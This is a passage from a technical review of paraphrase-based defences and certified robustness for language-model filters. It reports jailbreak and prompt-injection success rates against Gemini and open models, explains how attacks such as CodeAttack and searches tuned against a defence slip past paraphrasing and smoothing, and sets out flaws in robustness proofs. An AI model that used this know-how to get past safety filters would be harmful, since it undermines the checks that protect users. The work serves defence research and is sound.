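| Gemini 2.0 Flash, paraphrasing, attack tuned against the defence | 4.8% | 31.2% | 95.2% |

Paraphrasing worked best against the attack with random tokens, as Bayes' rule predicts. But it also stopped nearly all of Actor Critic's fluent attacks on Gemini 1.5, so fluent attacks do not always survive paraphrasing. Some of them probably depend on exact phrasing almost as much as nonsense strings do.

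The results for Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 are not directly comparable, because the attacks on 1.5 used emails and those on 2.0 used calendar invitations. Still, testing only the older version would have badly misled a developer about the newer one. Shi and colleagues conclude that each version needs fresh tests.

Tuning the attacks against the defence made TAP succeed almost every time but made the other two attacks weaker. Shi and colleagues suspect that the defended system gave those two searches too little useful feedback. The results for the untuned attacks support this, since they show that some texts could get past the defence and that the tuned searches failed to find them.

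Unlike Jain and colleagues, they saw no loss of quality on harmless text, but they measured quality only on summaries of spam emails. They warn that long or detailed prompts could fare worse. They also point out that a paraphraser with stricter rules than the assistant can refuse text that the assistant should have handled.

A more recent audit, *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), found no benefit from a version of semantic smoothing that used seven rewrites per prompt. It tested 100 fluent jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, on six open-weight models of 14 to 35 billion parameters. On average, attacks succeeded 16.0 percent of the time with the defence and 13.3 percent without it, a difference small enough to be chance. Four of the six models refused every attack without the defence, so it could not lower the success rate on those. On the other two, the success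 rate rose with the defence, from 24 to 32 percent for Phi-4 and from 56 to 62.5 percent for Granite 4.1.

Pratap and colleagues explain this by arguing that a role-play jailbreak works through its meaning, so a rewrite that preserves the meaning preserves the attack. They argue similarly that when a defence hides 30 percent of the words and asks the model to fill them in, the visible words largely determine the hidden ones, so the model rebuilds the attack. However, this defence raised the attack success rate on Phi-4 to 36 percent but halved it on Granite to 28 percent. Some of these prompts must therefore have depended on more than their general meaning.

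Differences in how the attacks were made may explain much of the gap between this audit's results and those of Ji and colleagues. PAIR and AutoDAN search for wording that works on one particular model, so almost any change to that wording will break some of the attacks. Nobody had tuned the public jailbreaks to these six models, and a jailbreak that people copy and adapt has already been shown to work after some rewording. If so, paraphrasing would defend well against optimised text but poorly against ordinary persuasion.

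SemanticSmooth also did poorly on models that read both images and text. In *Blind, Not Weak* (2026), a suite of attacks succeeded against InternVL3 83 percent of the time with the defence and 94 percent without it. On another model, the whole benefit came from stopping one attack, CodeAttack, which disguises a request as a programming task. Paraphrasing may well remove this disguise, since it tends to turn unusual formats back into plain sentences.

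### Rewriters trained to filter

A general paraphraser filters only by accident, but researchers can also train a model to do it. Gupta and colleagues built ATINTER on T5, an older language model, to protect text classifiers. They ran an attack called TextFooler, which swaps words for synonyms one at a time until the classifier makes a mistake, and saved the text after every swap. They then trained the rewriter, T, to satisfy two conditions:

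T(x'ᵢ) = x for every step i of the attack

T(x) = x when nobody has changed the text

The first condition trains the model to undo an attack at any stage, and the second trains it to leave ordinary text unchanged. A model that met both perfectly would return exactly one text for each attack, which would be ideal for defence but would give the narrowest possible perturbation set.

Gupta and colleagues trained one rewriter on SST-2, a collection of short film reviews, then used it without retraining to protect classifiers for other tasks. The table gives the accuracy they report under the TextFooler attack, which they calculate as 100 minus the attack's success rate.

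| Classifier's task | No rewriter | Rewriter trained on SST-2 | Rewriter trained on the same task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of reviews in SST-2 | 4.8% | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| Sentiment of reviews in another collection | 10.7% | 29.3% | 21.1% |
| Topic of news articles | 18.2% | 30.8% | 73.0% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 1.1% | 2.8% | 16.1% |

The rewriter trained on film reviews also helped on news, despite the very different texts and labels, but it achieved only 23 percent of the improvement that came from training on news. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the figure was 11 percent. On the second collection of reviews, it did better than a rewriter trained on that collection, probably because its own training set, SST-2, is about six times larger. A learned filter, like a paraphraser, therefore works best on text similar to its training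 text.

How much paraphrasing helps also depends on the attack. Against BAE, which uses a language model to choose replacement words that suit the sentence, paraphrasing barely changed the SST-2 classifier's accuracy, raising it from 33.9 to 34.2 percent. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to BAE's different way of choosing words. Another possible reason is that words that suit the sentence look ordinary, so the paraphraser has little to detect.

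Larger rewriters did better. Average accuracy across five attacks on SST-2 was about 20 percent without a rewriter, 21.9 percent with a 60-million-parameter rewriter and 45.9 percent with a 3-billion-parameter one. In every transfer test, accuracy on clean text fell by about one percentage point or less. ATINTER has an advantage over a paraphrase prompt because its training penalises changes to ordinary text. Gupta and colleagues did not test attacks aimed at the rewriter itself, and they advise anyone who uses it to run such tests.

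Other trained filters do not paraphrase. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) traces them to a method that masks words in the received text and has a language model fill the gaps. A later system, DiffuseDef, adds noise to the classifier's internal representation of the text and then removes the noise in steps. A filter of this type can improve a classifier's accuracy under attack, but it produces no new text, so there are no rewordings to inspect.

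### Why a successful filter is not a certificate

The success rates in these tests are averages over existing attacks. A statistical bound based on them would hold only for new attacks from the same source, and an attacker can choose a different one. On Gemini 2.0, one attack got past the paraphrase defence in 18 percent of attempts, and another got past the same defence in 77 percent.

A failed search for attacks is also weak evidence of robustness. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) built a stronger version of the string attack and ran it against seven defences on 50 harmful requests. Chatbots whose defences involve no randomness refused almost none of the attacked requests, while those whose defences randomly alter the prompt refused 62 to 88 percent. Chen and colleagues argue that the higher refusal rates do not reflect real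 robustness, because randomness obstructs the attacker's search and makes it miss attacks that exist. They did not test paraphrasing, but a paraphraser that draws its words at random could obstruct a search in the same way.

A certificate would have to cover attacks that nobody has found. *MaskPure* (2024), which also cleans text before classifying it, aims to cover every version of a text with d changed tokens, so a proof has a definite set of attacks to cover. To certify a paraphrase filter, someone would have to prove that the generator removes the attack from every text an attacker might send. No formula describes the generator's behaviour in a way that would allow such a proof, and an attacker who knows the paraphraser can make it keep a chosen string in its output. SemanticSmooth borrows its vote from randomized smoothing but, as Pratap and colleagues note, has no formal guarantee.

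Even a filter that never failed would not supply the perturbation set a certificate needs. If the filter turns the attacked painkiller question into five plain questions, a vote over those five correctly treats the message as medical. But a certificate over them would cover only a more ordinary text than the one received, as with the tidied dosage instruction. Adding the received text to the set would show that the classifier labels it differently, but the set would still contain no other text with an adversarial string.

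The defence also cannot limit unfaithful paraphrasing to the text an attacker added. A generator that drops a nonsense string because it looks odd may drop "2.5 mg" for the same reason. ATINTER's training discourages this on text like its training data, and SemanticSmooth's network discourages it on prompts it treats as harmless, but neither prevents it in general.

A more faithful paraphraser therefore improves a certificate but can make paraphrasing a weaker defence. A generator that reproduced every story, format and odd string in its input would give a much better perturbation set for adversarial text, but it would also let most attacks through. So when a study reports that paraphrasing stopped an attack nearly every time, that is some evidence that the paraphrases would leave out the texts a certificate most needs to cover.

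## Certifying the original text or the received text

An operator can certify either the original message, before any attack, or the message that reaches the filter. In the painkiller example, x is the plain question and x' is the same question with the attacker's nonsense string added. A certificate at x guarantees that every text in S(x) gets the same label, so it rules out this attack only if x' is in S(x). A certificate at x' gives the same guarantee for S(x'), so x must be in S(x') for the certificate to show that the attack didn't change the label.

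For a norm ball these conditions are the same, because if an attacked image lies within ε of the original, the original lies within ε of the attacked image. *SAFER* gets this property for text by assuming that synonymy is symmetric. Each word's list contains the words whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its own, so if "film" is on the list for "movie", "movie" is on the list for "film". Even a small change to this rule could break the symmetry. If each list held the word's ten nearest neighbours instead, a rare word's list might include a common word whose own ten nearest neighbours were all common words.

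With a generator, neither condition implies the other. Given the attacked question x', g may drop the nonsense string and return the plain question x, but it will almost never add that string when given x. So x is in S(x') but x' is not in S(x). The reverse happens when g loses information. It may turn "Take 2.5 mg once a day" into "Take one dose a day", but it could recover the 2.5 mg from the second sentence only by luck.

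Published results mostly concern certificates at x. The usual score, certified accuracy, is the share of test texts that get both the correct label and a certificate. The test texts are normally unattacked, so the score reflects how g behaves on ordinary text. A filter could get a perfect score and still have no protection against the nonsense string. The operator could instead certify each message on arrival, but the result would depend on how g handles text the attacker wrote.

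### Certifying a message on arrival

Suppose the attack has worked, so that h(x) is "medical" and h(x') is "non-medical". The operator runs g on x' and checks whether every text in S(x') gets the same label as x'. If x is in S(x'), the check fails, because x has a different label. The check also fails if S(x') contains any other text that the classifier labels "medical".

If g drops the odd string, it returns plain questions about painkillers and wine. The classifier labels them medical, which differs from its label for x', so the system abstains and can pass the message to a person. Abstaining is right here, and it results from the same unfaithful rewording that makes paraphrasing useful as a defence. The system abstains only because it compares the paraphrases with x', not just with one another. The comparison also helps with the tidied overdose instruction. If the classifier labels "take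 25 mg" unsafe and "take one dose a day" safe, the system abstains instead of reporting a unanimous "safe". However, honest users with unusual messages get no certified answer whenever tidying changes the label.

If g copies x', then S(x') contains only x' and the check passes. The attacker's message goes through as non-medical, with a certificate.

If g produces unrelated text, certification depends on how common the label is. Suppose the classifier labels 90 percent of the chatbot's messages non-medical. Five unrelated messages drawn at random would all get that label 59 percent of the time, so the attack would often get a certificate that has nothing to do with its content. Attackers trying to evade a filter usually want the label that most harmless messages get, so these accidental certificates tend to help them.

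Real generators mix these behaviours. Suppose each output has a 20 percent chance of being a plain question and is otherwise a copy. Then at least one of five outputs is a plain question 67 percent of the time, and one is enough to block the certificate. More samples would raise that probability, unless g always copies.

### Comparing the votes at two texts

Randomized smoothing requires g to produce similar outputs from x and x', but x need not be among the paraphrases of x'. Let π_x(t) be the probability that g returns the text t when given x, and let p_c(x) be the probability that the classifier gives label c to an output drawn from π_x. The smoothed system returns the label with the highest p_c(x).

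The total variation distance between the outputs at x and x' is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any set of texts A:

TV(x, x') = max over A of |π_x(A) − π_x'(A)|

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no text in common. Now take A to be the set of all texts that the classifier labels c. Then π_x(A) is p_c(x) and π_x'(A) is p_c(x'). The maximum covers every set, including this one, so:

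|p_c(x) − p_c(x')| ≤ TV(x, x')

*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020) proves this for noise added to images, but the argument works for any kind of random output.

Suppose "medical" has a probability of 0.9 at x and "non-medical" has 0.1. If the distance is δ, "medical" has at least 0.9 − δ at x' and "non-medical" has at most 0.1 + δ. "Medical" is guaranteed to remain the top label only if 0.9 − δ > 0.1 + δ, which means δ must be below 0.4. In general, δ must be less than half the gap between the probabilities of the top two labels. A particular classifier might keep its answer at a larger distance, but the 2020 paper shows that a guarantee for every possible classifier, including randomized ones, requires a limit on this distance.

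The distance is the same in both directions, so a system that sees only x' could use it to draw a conclusion about x. If "non-medical" had a probability of 0.9 at x' and the distance to x was below 0.4, the vote at x would also be "non-medical", so the attack would not have changed the vote.

For this kind of certificate, g needs to behave differently. If g always copies, it has no outputs in common at x and x', so the distance is 1 and no certificate is possible. If g drops the nonsense string 70 percent of the time and then behaves exactly as it does at x, the distance is at most 0.3, and "medical" keeps at least 60 percent of the vote. If g's output did not depend on its input, the distance would be 0 everywhere, and every vote would be stable but useless. So smoothing works best when g turns many different inputs into the same few outputs, which a faithful paraphraser should not do.

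### Who could bound the distance

Anyone can calculate the distance when the substitutes come from synonym lists. *SAFER* replaces each word at random with one from a list of up to 100. If the lists for a word and its substitute have 95 of 100 words in common, the distance for that word is 0.05. The overlaps multiply across a sentence, so R such substitutions give a distance of 1 − 0.95^R. Five substitutions give 0.23, which is safe for a top label at 0.9, but ten give 0.401, which is just over the limit. The method uses the smallest overlap between each word's list and those of its synonyms, so the bound covers every allowed substitution and there is no need to test each one.

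The designer has to lengthen the lists to make them overlap more. The following results are for a small neural network that classifies film reviews.

| Words per list | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

The gap between the two kinds of accuracy shrinks from 23 points to 2 as the lists grow. But lists of 1,000 words include so many poor substitutes that the classifier loses much of its accuracy.

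*Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) describes how smoothing can use a different distribution at every input, as long as the limits on the vote depend only on a known distance between inputs, such as the number of changed pixels. No known distance between texts provides such limits for a neural paraphraser, because one added word might make it refuse a request or answer a question instead of paraphrasing it.

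For a single known pair of texts, someone who runs the generator can estimate the total variation distance. A language model assigns a probability to any output given any prompt, so a tester can draw texts t from π_x and average this quantity:

max(0, 1 − π_x'(t) / π_x(t))

The estimate's expected value equals the total variation distance. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so 1,000 draws give an estimate within about 0.043 of the true value with 95 percent confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error. The tester needs the model's word-by-word probabilities, which a commercial interface may not provide.

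The bigger obstacle is that the tester needs both texts. Someone certifying x in advance doesn't know which x' an attacker will send, and a filter receives x' but not x. A certificate needs the largest distance over every pair the threat model allows. There is no formula for that maximum in a neural paraphraser, and a search for bad pairs gives only a lower bound.

### Noise that changes with the image

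Image researchers ran into the same problem when they tried to adjust smoothing to each image. The standard method adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. If the top label wins a share p of the noisy copies, the vote stays the same for every image within a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, that radius is 1.16. But the formula requires the system to use the same σ on the attacked image. If σ depends on the image, an attack changes both the image and the noise.

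Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) give a simple example of a false certificate. A classifier labels points on a plane 1 if they lie within a distance of 1 from the origin, and 0 otherwise. At each point, the system searches for the σ that gives the largest certified radius. At (50, 0), larger values of σ keep giving larger radii, and σ = 20 gives a radius of about 77. The system therefore certifies that every point within 77 of (50, 0), including the origin, gets the label 0. But if the search at the origin starts from σ = 0.25, it moves towards smaller values, and the system labels the origin 1.

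They then worked out how much σ can vary before certificates fail. For an image x₀ with noise σ₀ and a possible attack x₁ with noise σ₁, they looked for the classifier that gives the top label to a share p of the noisy copies of x₀ and the other label to as many noisy copies of x₁ as possible. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this worst-case classifier assigns the other label in the region where noisy copies of x₁ are most likely relative to noisy copies of x₀. The region is just large enough to contain a share 1 − p of the noisy copies of x₀. If σ₀ and σ₁ are equal, its boundary is flat. If σ₁ is smaller, the region is a ball, and if σ₁ is larger, it is everything outside a ball. The certificate fails if more than half of the noisy copies of x₁ fall in the region.

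This can happen even when x₁ and x₀ are the same image. A CIFAR10 image has 3,072 numbers, and the squared length of the noise, in units of σ₀², averages 3,072 with a standard deviation of 78. If σ₁ is 0.961 times σ₀, the average falls to about 2,837, which is three standard deviations lower. A classifier could therefore usually tell the two kinds of noise apart by length alone and label the noisy images differently.

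A corollary in Súkeník and colleagues turns this into a rule. For an image of N numbers, no certificate is possible if:

σ₁/σ₀ < √(1 − 2√(−ln(1 − p) / N))

For N = 3,072 and p = 0.99, −ln(0.01) is 4.605. Dividing by 3,072 and taking the square root gives 0.0387. Subtracting twice that from 1 gives 0.9226, whose square root is 0.9605. A slightly sharper theorem in the same paper gives 0.9615, and the paper's table of thresholds lists 0.961.

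| Image collection | Numbers per image | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 0.946 | 0.924 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | 3,072 | 0.973 | 0.961 | 0.953 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 196,608 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.994 |

Noise that is 4 percent narrower is therefore enough to rule out a certificate for a CIFAR10 image with p = 0.99. The true limit, calculated directly from the chi-squared distribution of the noise's squared length, is stricter, at about 0.970. This limit applies when the two images are identical, and σ₁ and σ₀ have to be even closer as the images move apart. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2021), in *SmoothMix*, also concluded that adjusting noise to each input causes problems in high dimensions.

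These thresholds don't apply directly to text, because a paraphraser has no σ and its outputs don't follow a normal distribution. But the same problem arises, because overlaps of 95 percent multiply over the words of a sentence, just as tiny differences in each pixel add up over thousands of pixels. A paraphraser that rewords x freely but nearly copies x' changes its output distribution far more than a 4 percent change in noise does.

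### Repairs and their costs

One repair is to store earlier certificates. In *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020) choose the σ for each image that gives the largest radius. They acknowledge that this makes the standard certificate unsound, so their system stores every image it has processed, with its label and certified region. If a new image falls inside a stored region, it gets the stored label. If its own region overlaps a stored one with a different label, the system trims the new one. With the same underlying classifier, certified accuracy on CIFAR10 at a radius of 0.5 rose from 40.1 to 47.8 percent, and no stored regions with different labels overlapped.

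Súkeník and colleagues object that the answers now depend on the order in which images arrive. An attacker who submits a mislabelled image first can set the wrong label for everything in its region. The memory also grows with use, and two phones running the same classifier can contradict each other's certificates unless they synchronize. The lack of overlaps is weak evidence that the radii are meaningful, because a few thousand test images are spread thinly. Súkeník and colleagues estimate that assigning every CIFAR10 test image an arbitrary radius of 4 or 5 would cause no overlaps. The standard certificates in that experiment all had radii below 2.

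A text filter with such a memory would have the same weaknesses. It would also have to decide whether a new message belongs to a stored S(x). That is easy if S(x) is a finite list, but a new message will rarely match a listed paraphrase word for word.

Another repair is to let the noise vary only slowly. Súkeník and colleagues limit how fast the logarithm of σ can change with distance, then certify against the largest and smallest σ possible for an attacked image. In their experiments, σ could change by only about 1 or 2 percent per unit of distance. The system added more noise to images far from their nearest neighbours in the training data. This gave better certificates than constant noise when the basic noise level was low, but generally worse ones when it was high, and it made no significant difference to accuracy on clean images. They also prove that, for the same σ₀ and p, their certificate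 can never have a larger radius than the standard one, so any benefit has to come from choosing a better σ₀ for each image. To use this repair for text, someone would have to prove a bound showing that a paraphraser's outputs change slowly as its input changes, and nobody has such a bound.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) proves that the noise level σ only has to be constant within the certified region, so it can vary elsewhere. A first smoothed model chooses σ from a short list and certifies that its choice stays the same within some radius. A second smoothed model uses that σ to classify the image and certifies the label within another radius. The final certificate uses the smaller radius, and its chance of error is at most the sum of the two models' chances of error. The system takes about 60 percent more computation than standard smoothing. On CIFAR10, it improved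 on earlier methods with adjustable noise by a relative 15.6 to 20 percent at radii between 0.5 and 1.

This could work for text if the first model chose between a few fixed synonym tables. It wouldn't work if the first model chose between settings of a neural paraphraser, such as cautious or bold, because the paraphraser would produce different distributions at x and x' even with the setting fixed.

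In *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025) choose the noise based on the clean image, x. Like Súkeník and colleagues, they recognize that a certificate can be unsound if the noise changes with the attacked input. In the most adaptive version of their method, a neural network uses x to set a separate noise level for each pixel. Their proof then applies these noise levels to every altered version of x, so the noise is constant within the region and the usual argument works.

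But the proof assumes that the system has x. In this version, the paper's prediction algorithm generates the noise from whatever input it receives. Given x', it uses the noise for x', and it can't compute the noise for x without x. Hong and colleagues explain that their certificate "conceptually ensures robustness" around x and does not involve adding noise to attacked inputs. The certificate is therefore valid for the votes around x with fixed noise, but not for the deployed system's answer to x'. Their simpler versions, which use one noise pattern for all images or for a whole dataset, don't have this problem.

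The equivalent for text would be to classify the attacked question using paraphrases of the original question. A pharmacy that kept the original of each instruction could do something like this, although it could also just compare the two texts. A chatbot that receives messages from strangers has no original to paraphrase.

### A filter that the proof leaves out

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) certifies a language model's answers against word substitutions, but its proof does not account for a step that depends on the input. First, a language model cuts the message down to a fixed number of important words. The system then makes 1,000 variants by masking random words and filling the gaps with similar ones. A semantic filter groups the variants by meaning and keeps only the largest group. The language model labels each variant in that group, and the system returns the most common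 label.

The proof starts from a sound idea. Suppose the shortened message has n words, each variant keeps s of them, and an attacker has changed d. The chance that a variant keeps at least one changed word is:

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. If a variant keeps none of the changed words, masking the original message and masking the attacked one give the same text. The vote shares can therefore differ by at most Δ, the share of variants that keep at least one changed word. With 20 words of which 4 stay visible, Δ is 0.20 for one changed word, 0.37 for two and 0.51 for three. A top label with 0.9 of the votes is safe against two changes, because losing 0.37 still leaves it with more than half.

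This argument can bound the total variation distance even for a neural generator, provided that the generator receives only the masked text. The bound is then the same however the generator fills the gaps. But the certificate covers a fixed number of substituted words, not free rewordings or a string added at the end. A generator given only 4 words of a 20-word question also can't reliably reproduce what the user asked.

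*CluCERT* fills the gaps mainly with synonyms of the hidden words. This breaks the proof, which assumes that the filled-in text depends only on the words the mask leaves visible. If an attacker replaces "painkillers" with "tablets" and the mask hides that word, the system fills the gap from the synonym list for "painkillers" in the original text and from the list for "tablets" in the attacked text. The resulting variants can therefore differ even though the changed word is hidden in both. The assumption would hold if a language model filled the gaps from context alone.

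The proof also multiplies Δ by a factor γ, the chance that the prediction changes when a variant keeps a changed word. Wang, Jin and colleagues set γ equal to the top label's share of the vote instead of bounding it, assuming that the prediction doesn't depend on which words the mask leaves visible. But attackers tend to change the words that matter most, and the classifier is more likely to get the original message right when it can see those words. The approximation therefore probably makes the certificate too generous, though not by much when the top label's share is close to 1.

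The first step, in which a language model shortens the message, has a similar problem. The certificate counts changes to the shortened message, but the model might choose different words once an attacker has changed one. A single substitution in the full message could then change several words in the shortened version.

The most serious gap is in the proofs' treatment of the semantic filter. The theorem about Δ covers a vote over all the variants, but the certification algorithm counts only the variants in the largest group and applies the same limit. A second theorem assumes that the filter raises the top label's share at the original message, and concludes that the certified radius grows. Neither theorem covers what the filter does at the attacked message, where a different group may be the largest.

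An invented example shows how this can produce a false certificate. Of 1,000 variants of the original message, the classifier labels one group of 520 medical and another group of 480 non-medical. An attack shifts 50 variants from the first group to the second, leaving 470 and 530. Without the filter, "medical" starts at 52 percent, and a change of 5 points could remove its majority, so the system correctly declines to certify. With the filter, only the medical group is kept, so "medical" starts at 100 percent and appears safe against any change below 50 points. But at the attacked message the filter keeps the other group, and "non-medical" gets 100 percent.

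The filter accounts for only a small part of the reported improvement. It raised the average certified radius from 1.51 to 1.58 changed words on film reviews and from 3.38 to 3.51 on news articles. Attacks also succeeded less often against the full method than against two earlier methods, and that result doesn't depend on the proof.

A filter can be sound if it evaluates each variant without using the message or the other variants, and if the system counts each discarded variant as a vote for no label. The filter is then effectively part of the classifier, and the limit on the vote still applies. It could widen the gap between the top two labels by discarding mostly wrong votes, but by less than in *CluCERT*, where discarded variants are left out of the total. However, it couldn't check whether a variant means the same as the message, because that requires comparing the two.

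## Proofs over regions built from generated paraphrases

A designer can run the generator in advance instead of on each received text. The designer takes messages that a filter ought to catch, generates variants of each one, and proves that the classifier gives a single label to a whole region of embeddings around them. When a message arrives, the system only has to check whether its embedding lies in one of those regions. Casadio and colleagues studied this approach with an exact solver, so the proofs themselves are sound. The weakness is in the regions, because the generated text determines where they lie and how large they are.

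### From a sentence to a box

Casadio and colleagues built regions for the medical questions described earlier and for messages from the R-U-A-Robot dataset. Half of that dataset's 6,800 messages ask, or may be asking, whether the user is talking to a machine.

In the fullest version of the method, each message x gets up to 16 variants. Five have a typo, such as a swapped or repeated letter, and six change whole words, for example by deleting or reordering them. The other five are rewordings from Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot. Earlier experiments used Polyjuice, a rewriting model based on GPT-2. An embedding model turns the message and its variants into points, and the classifier takes 30 coordinates for each point.

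The region is the smallest box that contains all these points:

H(x) = [l₁, u₁] × [l₂, u₂] × … × [l₃₀, u₃₀]

Here lⱼ and uⱼ are the smallest and largest values of coordinate j among the points. A convex hull, the shape a tight skin over the points would make, would fit better but takes far too long to compute in 30 dimensions. Casadio and colleagues therefore rotate the data so that the directions in which it varies most line up with the axes, which makes the boxes tighter. If E(t) is the embedding of a text t, the perturbation set is:

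S(x) = {t : E(t) is in H(x)}

The solver then tries to prove that the classifier gives the label "medical", or "asks about a machine", at every point in the box. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the classifier in the benchmark based on this work at about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs. This benchmark was the only text task among the contest's 25. The proof does not cover the embedding model, which has at least 22 million parameters.

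Casadio and colleagues call the mismatch between such regions and language the embedding gap. Most points in a box are not the embedding of any text, and nobody can run the embedding model backwards to list the texts whose embeddings lie in a box. They also use the term for the embedding model's mistakes, such as placing two sentences with different meanings close together.

### How many boxes pass

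Verifiability is the share of boxes for which the solver completes a proof. To raise it, Casadio and colleagues used adversarial training, which repeatedly searches each box for the point the classifier handles worst and trains the classifier on it. The table gives verifiability with Marabou, their main exact solver. "After" gives the results for the best adversarially trained classifier for those boxes.

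| Variants used to build the boxes | Robot questions, before | Robot questions, after | Medical questions, before | Medical questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One repeated letter | 9.46% | 45.87% | 66.83% | 83.48% |
| Changes to whole words | 11.69% | 45.12% | – | – |
| Polyjuice rewordings | – | – | 61.57% | 82.24% |
| Typos, word changes and Vicuna rewordings, after a similarity filter | 2.56% | 21.89% | 58.71% | 73.47% |

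The highest figures for the two datasets, 45.87 and 83.48 percent, both come from boxes around a message and copies of it with one letter doubled, such as "Arre you a robot?" These figures are therefore evidence about typos rather than paraphrases. When the boxes also had to contain Vicuna's rewordings, the best figure for robot questions fell by more than half.

Simply adding the generated variants to the training data lowered verifiability, from 61.57 to 38.22 percent on the Polyjuice boxes. Verifiability also depends on the solver. For one classifier and one set of boxes, it ranged from 29 percent with CORA, an approximate verifier, to 88 percent with α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2024 contest.

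### A bad rephrasing inside a box

Vicuna's rewording "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", discussed earlier, is no longer a question about whether the chatbot is human. The box must contain every variant of the original message, so it extends to include this sentence.

As with any drift, the proof fails if the classifier labels the new sentence correctly, here as small talk. The solver returns the counterexample as a list of 30 numbers, so nobody can tell from it that the paraphraser was at fault. With an image generator, a person could at least look at the picture.

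If the classifier labels the sentence as a question about machines, the proof can succeed and guarantee the wrong label for both that sentence and other texts in the box. A box contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points, so it could easily include a question such as "Do you like talking to people?"

Adversarial training pushes the classifier towards this second outcome, because it penalises any point in the box that gets a different label. The test results fit this. For robot questions, training on the boxes raised the share of real questions caught from 91 to 99 percent, but precision, the share of flagged messages that were such questions, fell from 96 to 85 percent. If both classes are equally common in the test set, as they are in the whole dataset, the share of other messages wrongly flagged rose from about 4 to 17 percent. With the largest embedding model,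 it rose from about 3 to 66 percent. For medical questions with the smallest embedding model, it rose only from about 5 to 7 percent.

Bad paraphrases are probably not the whole explanation. Filtering out the paraphrases least similar to their originals barely changed the precision for robot questions, which went from 84.97 to 85.07 percent. Either the filter removed the wrong sentences or the two classes lie so close together that even boxes around good paraphrases overlap the wrong class.

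### What people thought of the generated sentences

Two annotators compared 290 generated variants, including 50 Vicuna rewordings from each dataset, with their originals. They rated similarity in meaning from 1 to 4 and judged whether the original label was still correct. The table gives both annotators' figures for the Vicuna rewordings.

| Judgement | Robot questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
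| Exactly the same meaning (4) | 54% and 76% | 46% and 50% |
| Same or similar meaning (3 or 4) | 74% and 76% | 74% and 70% |
| Label still correct | 78% and 70% | 88% and 74% |
| Label now wrong | 20% and 24% | 4% and 0% |
| Unsure about the label | 2% and 6% | 8% and 26% |

Vicuna preserved the meaning of medical questions no better than that of robot questions, and by the strictest rating it did worse on the medical ones. The medical label is so broad that Vicuna's paraphrases rarely fell outside it. Asked to rephrase "Where did my period go??", Vicuna produced "I seem to have misplaced my period", which takes the question literally but still mentions a period. For "Hair loss!" it returned five lines of mock-archaic English, including "Baldness is upon thee!" It also added low blood sugar to a question about headaches from not eating enough.

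The label for robot questions is narrow, so a small drift in meaning can change it. If 20 to 24 percent of Vicuna's outputs have the wrong label and the errors are independent, 67 to 75 percent of five-output sets contain at least one mislabelled output. A classifier that labelled every text correctly could then pass at most 25 to 33 percent of the boxes. At any higher rate, some proofs would guarantee wrong answers. The same calculation gives a maximum of 82 to 100 percent for medical questions. Without the filter, the trained classifiers passed 16 percent of the robot boxes and 71 percent of the medical ones.

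These ceilings are rough because they rest on 50 sentences per dataset, and the annotators agreed poorly about which sentences had kept their label (0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The paraphraser also can't explain all of the difference between the datasets, since robot boxes passed much less often even when the only change was a repeated letter.

The similarity filter discards any variant whose embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.6 or less to the original's. With the smallest embedding model, the filter kept 67 percent of Vicuna's rewordings of robot questions and 92 percent of its rewordings of medical questions, although the annotators saw about as much change of meaning in both. This is possibly because a medical term keeps two embeddings close whatever the rest of the sentence means. The filter uses the same embedding model as the boxes, so a bad paraphrase that this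 model places near the original passes the filter and ends up in the box. Filtering raised verifiability from 16 to 22 percent for robot questions and from 71 to 73 percent for medical ones, though part of that gain may come simply from smaller boxes.

Casadio and colleagues also measured overlap in wording with ROUGE-N, which counts the runs of N words that two texts share. After filtering, 47 percent of the words in the medical rewordings also appeared in the originals, but only 13 percent of the three-word runs did, so these were not near copies. Because the figure for three-word runs was 47 percent before filtering, the researchers suggest that the filter mainly removed sentences with long copied passages and invented additions. But the pre-filtering figure can't be an average of the same score, because the filter removed only 8 percent of the medical rewordings. Even if all of those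 had been exact copies, the average before filtering would have been at most 20 percent.

### An error measure that misses the paraphraser's errors

Embedding error is the share of boxes that contain at least one sentence from the wrong class. Casadio and colleagues propose that researchers report it alongside verifiability. In their tests, it never exceeded 3 of 3,400 boxes (0.09 percent) for robot questions, and it was zero for medical questions. One of the wrong-class sentences was "You a chump", a variant of "Are you a chump?" They conclude that embedding error is a real problem but not a severe one.

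The measure is less reassuring than it looks because the percentage is out of all boxes, while the count evidently covers only boxes with a proof, since it differs between classifiers tested on the same boxes. In the worst case, only about 740 boxes had proofs, so the rate among those boxes is about 0.4 percent.

A bigger problem is that the test's wrong-class sentences are all variants of messages that were in the wrong class from the start. "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" is a variant of a genuine question about machines, so the test treats it as belonging in its box. The annotators' ratings suggest that most robot boxes contained such a sentence before filtering, but none of these sentences count towards embedding error.

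The zero for medical questions is also weak evidence about paraphrases, because only 1,137 of the 12,709 non-medical sentences in that test were Vicuna rewordings. The others had typos or changes to whole words.

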